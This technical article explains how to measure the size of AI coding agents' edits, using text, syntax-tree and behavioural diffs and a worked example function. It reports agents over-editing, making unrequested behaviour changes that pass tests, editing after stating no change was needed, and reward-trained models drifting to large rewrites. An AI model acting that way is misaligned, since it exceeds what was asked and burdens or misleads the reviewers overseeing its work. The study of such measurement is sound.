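# Measuring how much an AI agent changed: text, syntax-tree and behavioural diffs

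## Why passing tests does not show how much an agent changed

An AI coding agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run programs to carry out a request written in ordinary language. People mostly judge its work with tests, short programs that call the edited code and check the answers. Tests can show that the new code works on the cases they try, but not how much of the old code the agent replaced. Separate measures deal with that. Some count changed characters or lines, some compare the structure of the old and new programs, some run both versions and look for differences in the results, and some break the edit into pieces to find which ones mattered.

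*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an example of why it is useful to measure how much an agent changed. The researchers planted a bug on one line of a function, so they knew that repairing that line was enough to make all five of the function's tests pass. OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 fixed the function by deleting 5 lines and adding 60, and its version passed the same five tests. A score based only on passes and failures would be the same for both repairs.

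GPT-5.4 is no longer a new model, and it was among the heaviest over-editors of the 50 model configurations in that paper. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stayed much closer to the original code on the same tasks. But *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between passing tests and editing sparingly. Leading models passed more than 76% of the tests, while fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary, even when they were instructed to debug minimally.

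Zhu and colleagues categorised the extra code in 530 repairs that passed the tests but differed especially widely from the known fix. About 64% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks, about 63% solved the whole task again when a local repair would have been enough, and nearly a quarter added polish to plots or reports. One repair could fall into several categories. A careful programmer might write much of this code when starting from nothing, but here the function already existed.

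### Footprint, patch and oracle

An *artifact* is whatever the agent edits, such as a single function, a whole repository (all of a project's files), an essay or a spreadsheet. The agent's *footprint* is everything it changed in the artifact, whether or not the change was wanted. A *patch* is the set of changes that turns the old version into the new one. Programmers usually read a patch as a *diff*, which lists the lines removed and the lines added.

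*Over-editing* means changing more than the request required, even if the result works. A large change is not over-editing if the request called for it, as when somebody asks for a rewrite. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined successful patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, and found that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. However, 61% of what the study counted as extra edits were in test files. Perhaps nobody had asked for those tests, but many reviewers would welcome them, so it is less clear that adding them was over-editing.

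To judge whether an edit is excessive, we compare it with a *reference patch*, which is either a known minimal fix or the change that the project's developer actually made. For a planted bug, the minimal fix is known because it simply reverses the planted change. For real bugs, usually only the developer's change is available, and developers also tidy up, add guards and fix neighbouring problems. Goel and colleagues reverted the code blocks in developers' patches one at a time and found that the tests still passed for 33% of the blocks. Some of those blocks did useful work that the tests never exercised, so the figure overstates how much of the patches was unnecessary. It does show that a developer's patch is not necessarily the smallest sufficient fix.

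The last term is the *oracle*, which is whatever decides if a version is acceptable. In practice this is nearly always a set of tests. An oracle gives a yes or no answer about the finished version, and that answer is only as good as the cases it covers. Human maintainers are a stricter oracle. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that had passed a benchmark's tests.

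### Three senses of an intrusive edit

*Intrusiveness* is how much an edit disturbs the artifact, as judged by the people who own or review it. People who complain that an edit is intrusive may mean quite different things, and the differences matter for measurement.

One complaint is that patches take work to review, because somebody has to read each one, understand it and decide if it is safe. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, and 41% said that their agents often over-engineered solutions. Half of the respondents both agreed that agents had reduced their workload and rated at least five kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding.

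*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) argues that a misleading sentence from a chatbot can be forgotten, but an unnecessary edit has to be reviewed and then maintained for as long as it stays in the code. The paper also tested agents by repeatedly prompting them to improve code. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 kept editing in 71.7% of the turns in which its own reply stated that no change was needed.

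A second complaint is that an edit can leave good code that nobody on the team recognises. The people who maintain a piece of code know what the variables are called, which step comes first and where the special cases are, and an edit can discard all of that. In one repair that Zhu and colleagues describe, a function that counted fruit needed a small correction to its check for empty input. The model DeepSeek V3.2 replaced the counting code with explicit dictionaries and loops, changing how data moved through the function. The new version passed its tests and might even be easy to read, but it still departed from the original. Zhu and colleagues kept the two complaints apart when they showed experienced developers pairs of patches, asking which patch was easier to review and, separately, which preserved the original implementation more faithfully.

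They did not ask those developers about the third complaint, that an edit changes what the program does in ways nobody requested. But they did sort the 530 repairs by type, and about 35% fell into a category that covers this complaint, "contract drift", meaning altered outputs or side effects. One of these repairs was to a function that recorded processor usage in a file, one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the planted bugs but also changed the file's format to a single array of all the measurements. The tests passed, but another program that read the file line by line would probably have broken.

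Such cases reflect a general weakness of testing that also appears in real repositories. For *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) generated new tests to expose differences in behaviour between developers' fixes and patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 260 of 877 passing patches from three systems differed from the developer's version on some input. A difference is not necessarily a fault. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often a sign that nobody had settled what the program should do on that input. A reviewer would want to know about the difference in any of these cases, but the benchmark's tests had not revealed it.

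### One function, four patches

A measure can follow one of these complaints closely and miss the others altogether. A very small function is enough to show how. It adds up the prices that fall below a limit:

```python
def total(prices, limit):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p < limit:
            s = s + p
    return s
```

Prices are whole numbers of cents, and a refund appears in the list as a negative price. The code's owner asks only that a price exactly equal to the limit should count too.

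The *minimal fix* changes the comparison and leaves everything else alone. It serves as the reference patch.

```python
def total(prices, limit):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p <= limit:
            s = s + p
    return s
```

The *hidden change* makes the same correction and also wraps the price in `abs`, Python's function for dropping a minus sign.

```python
def total(prices, limit):
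    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p <= limit:
            s = s + abs(p)
    return s
```

The *rename* makes the correction and gives the running sum a longer name.

```python
def total(prices, limit):
    subtotal = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p <= limit:
            subtotal = subtotal + p
    return subtotal
```

The *rewrite* replaces the loop with one line that calls Python's built-in `sum` on a generator, an expression that produces the qualifying prices one by one.

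```python
def total(prices, limit):
    return sum(p for p in prices if p <= limit)
```

All four meet the request. Suppose the oracle is a single test that calls the function on prices of 500, 1000 and 1200 with a limit of 1000. The original function returns 500, which is wrong under the new rule. All four patched versions return 1500 and pass the test.

If the list is 500, 1000 and −300, where −300 is a refund, and the limit stays the same, the minimal fix, the rename and the rewrite all return 1200. The hidden change returns 1800 because it adds the refund instead of subtracting it. A shop that ran this version would overstate its takings every time a customer returned something. A reviewer in a hurry could easily approve the hidden change, because it is one short function call in a loop that otherwise looks the same as before.

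The rename is nearly the reverse case. It gives the same result as the minimal fix on every list of prices and runs the same steps in the same order. But its diff also touches lines unrelated to the request, and the one correction that matters is mixed in with them. Checking the extra lines takes a reviewer a few seconds in a six-line function. In a file where the variable appears eighty times, it would take longer, and a mistake in one of the eighty would be easy to miss.

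People would disagree about how intrusive the rewrite is. Many Python programmers would prefer it to the original because it is shorter and behaves just as the minimal fix does. Someone who wants to preserve the original form would object that hardly any of the function's body survives, and that the reviewer has to check the new line from scratch because there is no old line to compare it with. So there is no single correct ranking of these four patches. The hidden change is plainly the worst by unrequested behaviour, but close to the best by how much of the old text remains.

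### Comparing a measure with a judgment

Research on whether a measure tracks what people mean by "intrusive" often uses three statistics. *Spearman correlation* compares two rankings of the same items. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. *Cohen's kappa* measures how well two sets of labels agree after allowing for chance agreement, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a measure gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case (such as an unneeded edit) than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

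Kappa can reflect the thing under study as well as the raters. Zhu and colleagues had five AI models independently label 500 repairs, and measured their agreement with a version of kappa that handles more than two raters. The models reached 0.90 on whether a repair had added unrequested features, but only 0.40 on contract drift. Judging from a diff whether a program's behaviour has changed seems to be much harder than spotting an added feature such as a new plot legend, which is one reason to run the two versions instead of only reading them.

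Developers of AI models can also use a measure as a training target. To train a model on a *reward*, they have it attempt a task many times, score each attempt with a program, and adjust the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to repair code with a reward based only on correctness. As training went on, the model produced more correct repairs but also over-edited more and more, making large rewrites that happened to work. Such a reward does not discourage large rewrites. Under the single test above, the minimal fix and the other three patches would all earn the same score, including the patch that miscounts refunds.

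## Counting changed characters, tokens and lines

The simplest way to measure a patch is to treat the old and new versions as two sequences of symbols and count the changes between them. The *edit distance* between two sequences is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other. Its best-known form is the *Levenshtein distance*, which the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. Inserting, deleting or substituting a symbol each counts as one change. For code, the symbols can be characters, lines or *tokens*. A token is the smallest unit a parser reads, such as a name, an operator or a bracket.

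### Computing the distance by hand

There are usually many ways to turn one sequence into another, and trying them all would take far too long. The standard method starts with short beginnings of the two sequences and works up. Write d(i, j) for the distance between the first i symbols of the old version and the first j symbols of the new one. Then:

```
d(i, 0) = i
d(0, j) = j
d(i, j) = the smallest of:
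    d(i-1, j) + 1        (delete the old symbol)
    d(i, j-1) + 1        (insert the new symbol)
    d(i-1, j-1) + c      (pair the two symbols)
```

Here c is 0 if the two symbols are the same and 1 if they differ, since pairing different symbols means substituting one for the other. The first two lines cover the cases where one side is empty, so only deletions or only insertions are possible.

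The hidden change turned `s + p`, which has three tokens, into `s + abs(p)`, which has six. The full table for that edit is small enough to fill in by hand, with the old tokens down the side and the new ones along the top:

| | (nothing) | `s` | `+` | `abs` | `(` | `p` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| `s` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| `+` | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
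| `p` | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each cell depends only on the cells above it, to its left, and diagonally up and to the left. For the cell in the bottom row under `p`, coming from above gives 3 + 1 = 4, and coming from the left gives 2 + 1 = 3. The diagonal route gives 2 + 0 = 2, because the two tokens match. The cell gets the smallest of these, 2. The bottom right corner gives the distance, which is 3, for inserting `abs` and two brackets.

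The 1 in the bottom row under `abs` comes from substituting `abs` for `p`. That substitution turns `s + p` into `s + abs` with the fewest changes, but the whole edit takes fewer changes if `p` is kept and tokens are inserted around it. The table includes both possibilities until the end.

### The four patches in tokens

The original `total` function has 28 tokens, not counting indentation and line breaks. The minimal fix replaces `<` with `<=`, so its distance is 1. The hidden change makes the same substitution and adds three tokens, for a distance of 4. The rename also corrects the comparison and replaces `s` in four places, for a distance of 5.

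Below the function's first line, the original has 20 tokens and the rewrite has 13. The best alignment keeps seven tokens unchanged: `for p in prices`, `if p` and `limit`. Converting the rest takes five substitutions, eight deletions and one insertion, so the distance is 14.

By this measure the hidden change is the second smallest of the four patches, although it is the only one that miscounts refunds. Token distance doesn't reflect what `abs` does. If the patch had used `int(p)` instead, which leaves whole numbers unchanged, the distance would also have been 4.

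### How a line diff works

A line diff is calculated slightly differently. The diff program looks for a *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of lines that appears in the same order in both versions, possibly with other lines in between. It keeps those lines and marks the remaining old lines as deleted and the remaining new lines as added. If the old version has N lines, the new one has M, and they share L, then the total number of deleted and added lines is D = N + M − 2L.

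The usual way to find these lines comes from *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986). Its example uses letters instead of lines, turning *abcabba* into *cbabac*. The longest common subsequence, *caba*, has four letters, so the edit takes three deletions and two insertions, giving D = 5.

Myers pictured the problem as a grid, with the old sequence along the top and the new one down the side. A step to the right deletes an old symbol, and a step down inserts a new one. A diagonal step keeps a symbol and is possible only where the two sequences match. Every route from the top left corner to the bottom right is a way to turn the old sequence into the new one, and the best route has the fewest deletions and insertions.

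The algorithm first finds how far it can get through the grid with no insertions or deletions, then with one, then with two, and so on. At each stage it records the farthest point it has reached on each diagonal. To get the next set of points, it adds one insertion or deletion and then follows the diagonal for as long as the files match. It stops when a route reaches the far corner. The running time grows with the length of the files multiplied by the number of differences, so the method is fast in the common case of a long file with few changes. It is still the default in Git, the version-control program that most software projects use.

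This algorithm treats each line as a single symbol and checks only whether two lines are equal. The minimal fix adds one character to one line, and the diff records one line deleted and one added. The diff would have recorded the same if the patch had replaced that line with a 200-character condition that called three other functions. A line count therefore cannot distinguish a one-character correction from a complete rewrite of the line.

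The table below gives the size of each patch in all three units. The character count includes spaces and line breaks. The table has two line counts because Levenshtein distance counts a line changed in place as 1, while a diff counts it as 2.

| Patch | Characters | Tokens | Lines (Levenshtein) | Lines deleted plus added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal fix | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden change | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
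| Rename | 29 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Rewrite | 57 | 14 | 5 | 6 |

The last column, which counts lines in the diff, reverses the order of the rename and the rewrite. The rename changes four lines in place, and the diff counts each one as a deletion and an addition, for a total of eight. The rewrite deletes five lines and adds one, for a total of six. Giving one variable a longer name therefore counts as a bigger edit than replacing the whole loop. The hidden change is second smallest in every column.

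The character distance of a rename depends on how long the new name is. This rename has a character distance of 29, and 28 of that comes from `subtotal` being seven letters longer than `s` and occurring four times. If the patch had called the variable `t`, the character distance would have been 5. The token distance is 5 with either name.

Researchers have used all three units. Zhu and colleagues chose tokens so that long names would not count for more than short ones. *QiMeng-PRepair* counts lines, and *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models edit one another's code, counts characters. The choice may matter less over many repairs than for a single one. When Zhu and colleagues scored 1,123 correct repairs by both tokens and lines, after subtracting the size of the known fix, the Spearman correlation between the two scores was 0.91. Four methods of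 training a model also ranked in the same order under both units. But those repairs were all to short functions with small planted bugs, and averaging can easily hide a reversal like the one in the table.

### Removing comments and formatting first

An agent that converts a file's indentation from tabs to spaces changes nearly every line without changing what the program does. To keep such edits from inflating the count, researchers usually clean up both versions before comparing them. Zhu and colleagues remove comments and formatting-only differences. Zhong and colleagues, who work with Rust code, run both versions through the language's standard formatter and then remove comments and blank lines.

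This means the measure misses some edits that a code owner would care about. An agent could delete every comment in a file, including the warning that refunds are negative, and the distance would be 0. That is acceptable for measuring how much of the program's logic changed, but not for measuring how much the reviewer has to read.

Layout is also not always harmless to ignore. In Python, indentation determines which statements belong to a loop. Suppose that a patch makes the minimal fix and also indents `return s` by four more spaces:

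```python
def total(prices, limit):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p <= limit:
            s = s + p
        return s
```

The function now stops after the first price. For prices of 500, 1000 and 1200 with a limit of 1000, it returns 500 instead of 1500. But it has the same tokens in the same order as the minimal fix, so the distance between the two is 0 if layout tokens are left out. Python's own tokeniser produces tokens for indentation, and a measure that keeps them would detect the change. A Rust formatter doesn't carry this risk, because Rust marks its blocks with braces.

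### Dividing by length

A distance of 14 tokens is half the length of a 28-token function but only 0.7% of the length of a 2,000-token function. To compare edits to programs of different sizes, researchers usually divide the distance by another quantity, but they disagree about which quantity to use.

Zhu and colleagues divide by the number of tokens in the longer of the two versions, counting only the function's body. For the four patches to `total`, this gives 0.05 for the minimal fix, 0.17 for the hidden change, 0.25 for the rename and 0.70 for the rewrite. The score never exceeds 1, which makes it easy to read, but very large additions get similar scores. If an agent leaves a 20-token body unchanged and adds 200 tokens of validation around it, the score is 200/220, or 0.91. Adding 400 tokens instead raises the score only to 0.95.

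*QiMeng-PRepair* divides the number of changed lines by the number of lines in the original program and calls the result the *edit cost*. This ratio has no upper limit, so doubling the length of an addition doubles its edit cost. But one very large patch to a short function can dominate an average.

*QiMeng-PRepair* raises another objection to its own measure. Changing 1 line out of 3 gives the same ratio as changing 10 out of 30, though the larger edit is probably more work for whoever maintains the code. The same objection applies to dividing by the longer version. The ratio also depends on what counts as the artifact. The rewrite changes half of the function, but only 0.5% of a 2,800-token file that contains the function.

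They direct the objection at their main score, *fix_p*, where it does not quite apply. That score accepts a repair if it passes the tests and its edit cost is at most p times that of the reference patch. Both edit costs are divided by the length of the original program, so the length cancels out, leaving a ratio between two counts of changed lines. With p set to 2, a repair can change up to two lines where the reference patch changes one, and up to twenty where it changes ten.

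Zhong and colleagues avoid program length altogether. They had five models carry out the same editing tasks, and they rescaled each distance against the smallest and largest for that task:

```
rescaled distance = (distance - smallest) / (largest - smallest)
```

One study scaled the size of edits within each task, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, so that it could average over tasks that needed very different amounts of change. It then tested whether models alter other models' code more than their own. The four open-weight models did so in 14 of 16 pairings, though the difference was statistically significant in only 7.

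The rescaled distance measures an edit relative to the others in the pool, so it changes when the pool does. If the four patches to `total` came from four different models, their token distances of 1, 4, 5 and 14 would become 0, 0.23, 0.31 and 1. Without the rewrite, the other three would become 0, 0.75 and 1, so the score of the hidden change would more than triple although the patch was the same. The formula also fails when every model makes an edit of the same size, because it divides by zero. Zhong and colleagues had to leave out such tasks, along with any that one of the models had failed to answer.

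Rescaling can reverse a result. Zhong and colleagues compared two versions of a small model, Olmo3 7B, one instructed to edit as little as possible and the other trained with rewards for small edits. On code written by the model Qwen3.5, for the tasks that both versions solved, the instructed version changed fewer characters on average (65.74 against 72.19) but had the higher average after rescaling (0.37 against 0.26). The two averages can disagree because tasks with large edits dominate an average of raw distances, while rescaling gives every task the same range from 0 to 1. It is safer to report both, as Zhong and colleagues do.

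### Moved blocks

Neither Levenshtein distance nor a line diff has an operation for moving text. If an agent moves a block of code, both count the move as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. Swapping two neighbouring functions of 100 tokens each can count as up to 200 token edits, even though the code still contains all the same tokens.

*BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the history of Black, a Python code formatter. In one change, the developer moved a three-line block into one branch of a condition and copied it into another. Git's diff of the change has 4 deleted lines and 13 added ones, and a reader has to compare them to work out that the block was moved and copied.

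BDiff, the tool described in that paper, recognises seven kinds of edit. Single lines can be deleted, added, updated, split or merged, and blocks can be moved or copied. The tool starts with the deleted and added lines that Git reports and looks for exact splits and merges. It then lists possible updates, moves and copies, which often conflict because one added line may resemble several old ones. A line in a moved or copied block can differ from its original if the pair's similarity, based on Levenshtein distance, is above 0.6. BDiff gives each candidate a weight that favours long blocks, few further edits, similar surroundings and short distances. An optimal matching algorithm then picks a set of candidates that do not conflict.

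BDiff also counts a change of indentation as a move, which matters because agents often wrap existing code in a new check. Suppose a patch to `total` puts the loop inside `if prices:`, so the loop runs only when the list is not empty. A line diff shows three lines deleted and four added, a total of 7. BDiff would count one added line and one moved block, a total of 2. Token distance without layout is 3, all from the new line.

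Lu and colleagues tested BDiff on 2,244 pairs of files in Python, Java and XML. Git needed an average of 14.9 operations to describe a change, and BDiff needed 9.2. Ten raters scored the quality of the diffs from 1 to 6, giving BDiff an average of 5.73 and Git 4.61, but some found the many moves and copies confusing in complicated changes. In files that the researchers had altered automatically, so that the true edits were known, BDiff found about 82% of the block moves and more than 99% of the added lines. It does not look for single-line moves because too many of them turn out to be coincidences.

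Counting a move as one operation is closer to what the editor did, but it may understate the reviewer's work, because moving three lines counts the same as moving three hundred. A move can also change behaviour, for example when code that always ran ends up inside a condition.

### Renames and CodeBLEU

Recognising moves does not help with renames. When Olmo3 7B edited a function written by Qwen3.5, it shortened the variable name `tmp_dir` to `td` without being asked. Every text measure counts such a rename once for each occurrence or each line it appears on. This is a reasonable estimate of how much a reviewer will see in the diff, but it exaggerates how much the program has changed.

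One score does try to look past names. *CodeBLEU* (2020) introduced a measure, also called CodeBLEU, for judging generated code by its similarity to a reference solution. It is a weighted sum of four parts:

- BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short runs of tokens the two versions have in common.
- A weighted form of BLEU gives some tokens more importance than others. In the version that *Out of the BLEU* (2022) describes, it looks at single tokens and gives the language's keywords, such as `for` and `return`, five times the weight.
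- The syntax part represents each program as a tree of nested pieces and measures what share of the reference's subtrees also occur in the other program.
- The data-flow part compares how values pass between variables. It first replaces the variables' names with standard ones, numbered in order of appearance, so a consistent rename makes no difference to it.

Zhu and colleagues tried CodeBLEU as an alternative to token distance. To measure edit size, they compared each repair's similarity to the buggy original with the known fix's similarity to it. They examined two bugs on which CodeBLEU and token distance disagreed sharply. In both cases, OpenAI's o4-mini had changed fewer tokens but renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 had rewritten entire statements. CodeBLEU scored GPT-4.1's rewrites as the smaller edits.

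The data-flow part does not penalise renames, but the parts based on BLEU do, and they penalise scattered changes especially heavily. For example, the 28 tokens of the `total` function contain 25 runs of four consecutive tokens, and changing one token can break up to four of those runs. The rename changes five tokens in different places and breaks 14 runs. A patch that corrects the comparison and replaces all five tokens of `s = s + p` with different ones would change six tokens but break only 10 runs, because most of the changed tokens are next to each other. Measured by runs of four, this patch is a smaller edit than the rename, even though it replaces a whole statement.

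Zhu and colleagues picked these two cases because the disagreement was large, so the cases do not show how often CodeBLEU gets the order wrong. But they also found that CodeBLEU sometimes rated a model's repair as a smaller edit than the known fix. Half of the known fixes changed a single token, the fewest any repair can change.

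## Comparing syntax trees

Edit distance treats a program as a row of symbols, but programs also have a nested structure. In the `total` function, a loop contains a condition, the condition contains a comparison, and the comparison contains two names. A *syntax tree* (or AST, for abstract syntax tree) represents these nested parts and omits the program's layout. In the slightly simplified tree for the original function below, each line is one *node*, indented under the node that contains it.

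```
function total
    parameter prices
    parameter limit
    assign
        name s
        number 0
    for
        name p
        name prices
        if
            compare <
                name p
                name limit
            assign
                name s
                add
                    name s
                    name p
    return
        name s
```

The tree has 20 nodes. A node with nothing below it is a *leaf*, and a node together with everything below it is a *subtree*. The tree omits brackets and colons because the nesting carries the same information.

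Reformatting a file leaves its tree unchanged, so there is no need to clean up the layout before comparing two versions. But the tree does reflect indentation that changes a Python program's structure. If a patch indents `return s` into the loop, the `return` node moves from the function to the `for` node.

### Tree edit distance

*Tree edit distance* extends Levenshtein distance from sequences to trees. It is the smallest number of operations needed to turn one tree into the other, where each operation deletes a node, inserts a node or changes a node's label. Deleting a node moves its children up to its parent. Insertion is the reverse, so a new node can be placed between a parent and some of its children.

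Kaizhong Zhang and Dennis Shasha published the best-known algorithm in 1989. Like the table for sequences, it solves small problems first and builds on them. Deleting the top node of a tree can leave several separate trees, so the algorithm works with rows of trees. Let F be a row of old trees and G a row of new ones, with v at the top of the last tree in F and w at the top of the last tree in G. Then:

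```
d(F, G) = the smallest of:
    d(F without v, G) + 1      (delete v)
    d(F, G without w) + 1      (insert w)
    d(trees below v, trees below w)
      + d(trees left of v, trees left of w)
      + c                      (pair v with w)
```

Here c is 0 if v and w have the same label and 1 otherwise. Once v is paired with w, nodes below v can pair only with nodes below w, so the distance takes nesting into account and the rest of the problem splits in two.

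For the minimal fix, the distance is 1, since only the label of the `compare` node changes. The hidden change also inserts a `call` node above `p` and a node for the name `abs`, for a distance of 3. The rename relabels the comparison and four names, for a distance of 5. The rewrite has a much smaller tree:

```
function total
    parameter prices
    parameter limit
    return
        call
            name sum
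            generator
                name p
                for clause
                    name p
                    name prices
                    compare <=
                        name p
                        name limit
```

Its distance from the original is 16: nine deletions, three insertions and four label changes. One of the label changes replaces the number 0 in `s = 0` with the name `p`. A programmer wouldn't describe the edit that way, but changing a label counts as one operation, while deleting one leaf and inserting another counts as two.

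Exact tree edit distance is slow on large files. In the worst case, doubling the size of both trees makes Zhang and Shasha's algorithm do 16 times as much work. Later algorithms reduced this to about 8 times, but comparing two trees of 10,000 nodes can still take about a trillion steps. A few tools use the exact distance anyway, including Diff/AST, which can read Python, Java and several other languages, according to OCaml's *package diffast* (2025).

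Like Levenshtein distance, tree edit distance has no operation for moves. *SOLIDIFFY* (Eshghie, Åryd and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding one makes finding the shortest edit script NP-hard. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case, so most practical tools produce a good script that may not be the shortest.

### How GumTree finds an edit script

The most influential of these tools is GumTree, which Jean-Rémy Falleri and colleagues introduced in 2014. It first matches old nodes to new ones, then works out the edit operations.

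GumTree first looks for identical subtrees, starting with the tallest. It finds `s = s + p`, `s = 0` and `return s`, which together contain 10 of the 20 nodes. It usually matches individual leaves later, because a name like `p` occurs in several places and it's unclear which occurrences correspond.

Next it works from the bottom up through the unmatched nodes that have something below them. Two such nodes can match if they have the same type and enough of their contents already correspond:

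```
similarity = 2 × (matched pairs below both nodes)
             / (nodes below the old one + nodes below the new one)
```

The `compare` node has only two leaves below it, and neither is matched yet, so the node stays unmatched for now. The `if` node has eight nodes below it in each version, and five of them are already matched. Its similarity is 10/16, or 0.63, which is above GumTree's default threshold of 0.5.

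Whenever GumTree matches two containers, it also looks for more pairs among the unmatched nodes inside them. If the subtrees are small enough, it can use exact tree edit distance for this. Here that search pairs the two `compare` nodes and their leaves. When GumTree reaches the `for` node, nine of the eleven nodes below it are already matched, so the `for` node matches easily, and GumTree handles the function node last.

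GumTree turns the matching into operations using a method that Sudarshan Chawathe and colleagues published in 1996. Most tree-differencing tools do the same, according to *Concise, Type-Safe, and Efficient Structural Diffing* (2021). A matched node with a new value gives an *update*, and one with a new parent or a new place among its siblings gives a *move*. Unmatched nodes are *insertions* if they are in the new tree and *deletions* if they are in the old one. For the minimal fix, every node is matched and only the comparison has a new value, so the script is a single update.

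The table compares the four patches. The scripts in the last column are worked out by hand from the best available matching.

| Patch | Token distance | Tree edit distance | Edit script with moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal fix | 1 | 1 | 1 update |
| Hidden change | 4 | 3 | 4: 1 update, 2 insertions, 1 move |
| Rename | 5 | 5 | 5 updates |
| Rewrite | 14 | 16 | 19: 1 update, 4 insertions, 10 deletions, 4 moves |

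All three measures rank the patches in the same order. The hidden change is still the second smallest, since a call to `abs` is a small structure as well as a short piece of text. The rename takes as many edits as it did in tokens, because the tree has a separate node for each use of the variable. Eshghie and colleagues give a similar example from a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain), where renaming one variable took five updates.

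### Why the count depends on the tool

Two tools can give different counts for the same patch. In the hidden change, the old `p` is directly under the addition and the new one is under the call to `abs`. A tool that doesn't pair them will report a deletion and an insertion instead of a move. The script for the hidden change then has five operations, the same number as the rename.

The length of the script for the rewrite varies more. If a tool matches the comparison but nothing else in the old loop, the script has 22 operations instead of 19. If it matches only the function, its parameters and the `return` node, the script has 26.

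Tools also differ in what counts as one operation. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2020) uses scripts in which one operation can delete a node and everything below it. Deleting `s = 0` would then count as one operation instead of three. Brody, Alon and Yahav also note that moving a subtree takes one operation in their system but several in systems that insert nodes one at a time.

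The measured size of a change also depends on how the tree represents the code. In the simplified tree above, `<` is the value of the `compare` node, but Python's own parser makes it a separate node, with a different type from the node for `<=`. With that parser's tree, a tool that pairs only nodes of the same type would count the minimal fix as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, instead of one.

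The length of an edit script also depends on the tool's settings. In *Hyperparameter Optimization for AST Differencing*, Martinez, Falleri and Monperrus (2020) ran 2,025 configurations of GumTree on 100,000 pairs of Java files to find the settings that gave the shortest scripts. With the default Java parser, the best overall configuration shortened the script for about 29% of the pairs and lengthened it for about 3%. Choosing the best settings for each pair separately shortened 54% of the scripts with that parser, but only 16% with another parser, Spoon. Because the same pair of files can give different counts under different configurations, those counts are not comparable.

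Martinez and colleagues treated a shorter edit script as a better one, as most research on these tools does. The usual argument is that a shorter script gives a reviewer less to understand. But their best overall configuration lowered GumTree's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, which let it match containers with very little in common. Matching this loosely can shorten a script by pairing unrelated code.

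Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024) give an example from Buck, a build tool. A developer had moved nearly all of the method `getAllPaths` into a new method, `getAllPathsWork`, and kept the old method as a wrapper that called it. GumTree matched the old `getAllPaths` with the new `getAllPathsWork` because so much of their code was the same. Its diff was therefore shorter than a correct one would have been, but it wrongly showed a renamed method.

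In another of their examples, a developer replaced a Java loop with a chain of method calls, much as the rewrite of `total` replaces a loop with a generator. GumTree matched the condition and the statement inside the loop to the right parts of the new code. But it also matched the loop's body with the body of the whole method, and the loop's variable with the name of a method. Those last two matches would have been little help to someone checking that the new code did the same as the old.

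### Recognising a rename

Alikhanifard and Tsantalis argue that tools make these mistakes because they take too little account of how the programming language works. Their tool, RefactoringMiner 3.0, looks for *refactorings* in Java code. These are changes that reorganise code without changing what it does, such as renaming a variable or moving part of a method into a new one.

RefactoringMiner starts by matching classes, methods and fields whose names and types are the same in both versions. It then looks for matches among the rest, and compares the statements inside each pair of methods. Two statements that differ can match only if replacing some of their parts, such as a variable name, would make them identical. The tool then checks that the replacements are consistent.

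We can apply the same method to the rename in `total`. Replacing `s` with `subtotal` turns `s = 0` into `subtotal = 0` and also accounts for the changes to the addition and the `return` statement. Because this substitution works everywhere the variable occurs, the tool can report one renamed variable. A measure based on that report would give the patch a size of 2, one for the rename and one for the change to the comparison.

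That is a fair description of what the programmer did, but it makes the count less useful for estimating review work. Renaming a variable that appears eighty times would still add only 1. Someone who objects to unfamiliar names in their own code might also think 1 is too low. It would be sensible to report the number of renames separately from the number of places they touch.

RefactoringMiner can also match one piece of old code with several pieces of new code, or the reverse. This matters when an agent replaces two copies of the same code with a single shared method. A tool that matches each node at most once will match one copy to the shared method and either report the other as deleted or match it to unrelated code.

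To test their tool, Alikhanifard and Tsantalis built a benchmark of 800 bug-fixing commits and 188 refactoring commits (a *commit* is a recorded set of changes to a project). They ran several tools on each commit, then inspected and corrected the matches by hand, which took six person-months. *Precision* is the share of a tool's matches that are in the benchmark, and *recall* is the share of the benchmark's matches that the tool found. The table gives both as percentages, with precision first, for matches between statements and larger units.

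| Tool | Bug-fixing commits | Refactoring commits | Code affected by a renamed variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefactoringMiner 3.0 | 99.8 / 99.6 | 99.7 / 99.5 | 100 / 98.6 |
| GumTree 3.0 (greedy version) | 99.2 / 98.4 | 91.5 / 74.1 | 53.8 / 41.5 |
| MTDiff | 98.4 / 98.2 | 93.3 / 75.7 | 51.1 / 41.0 |

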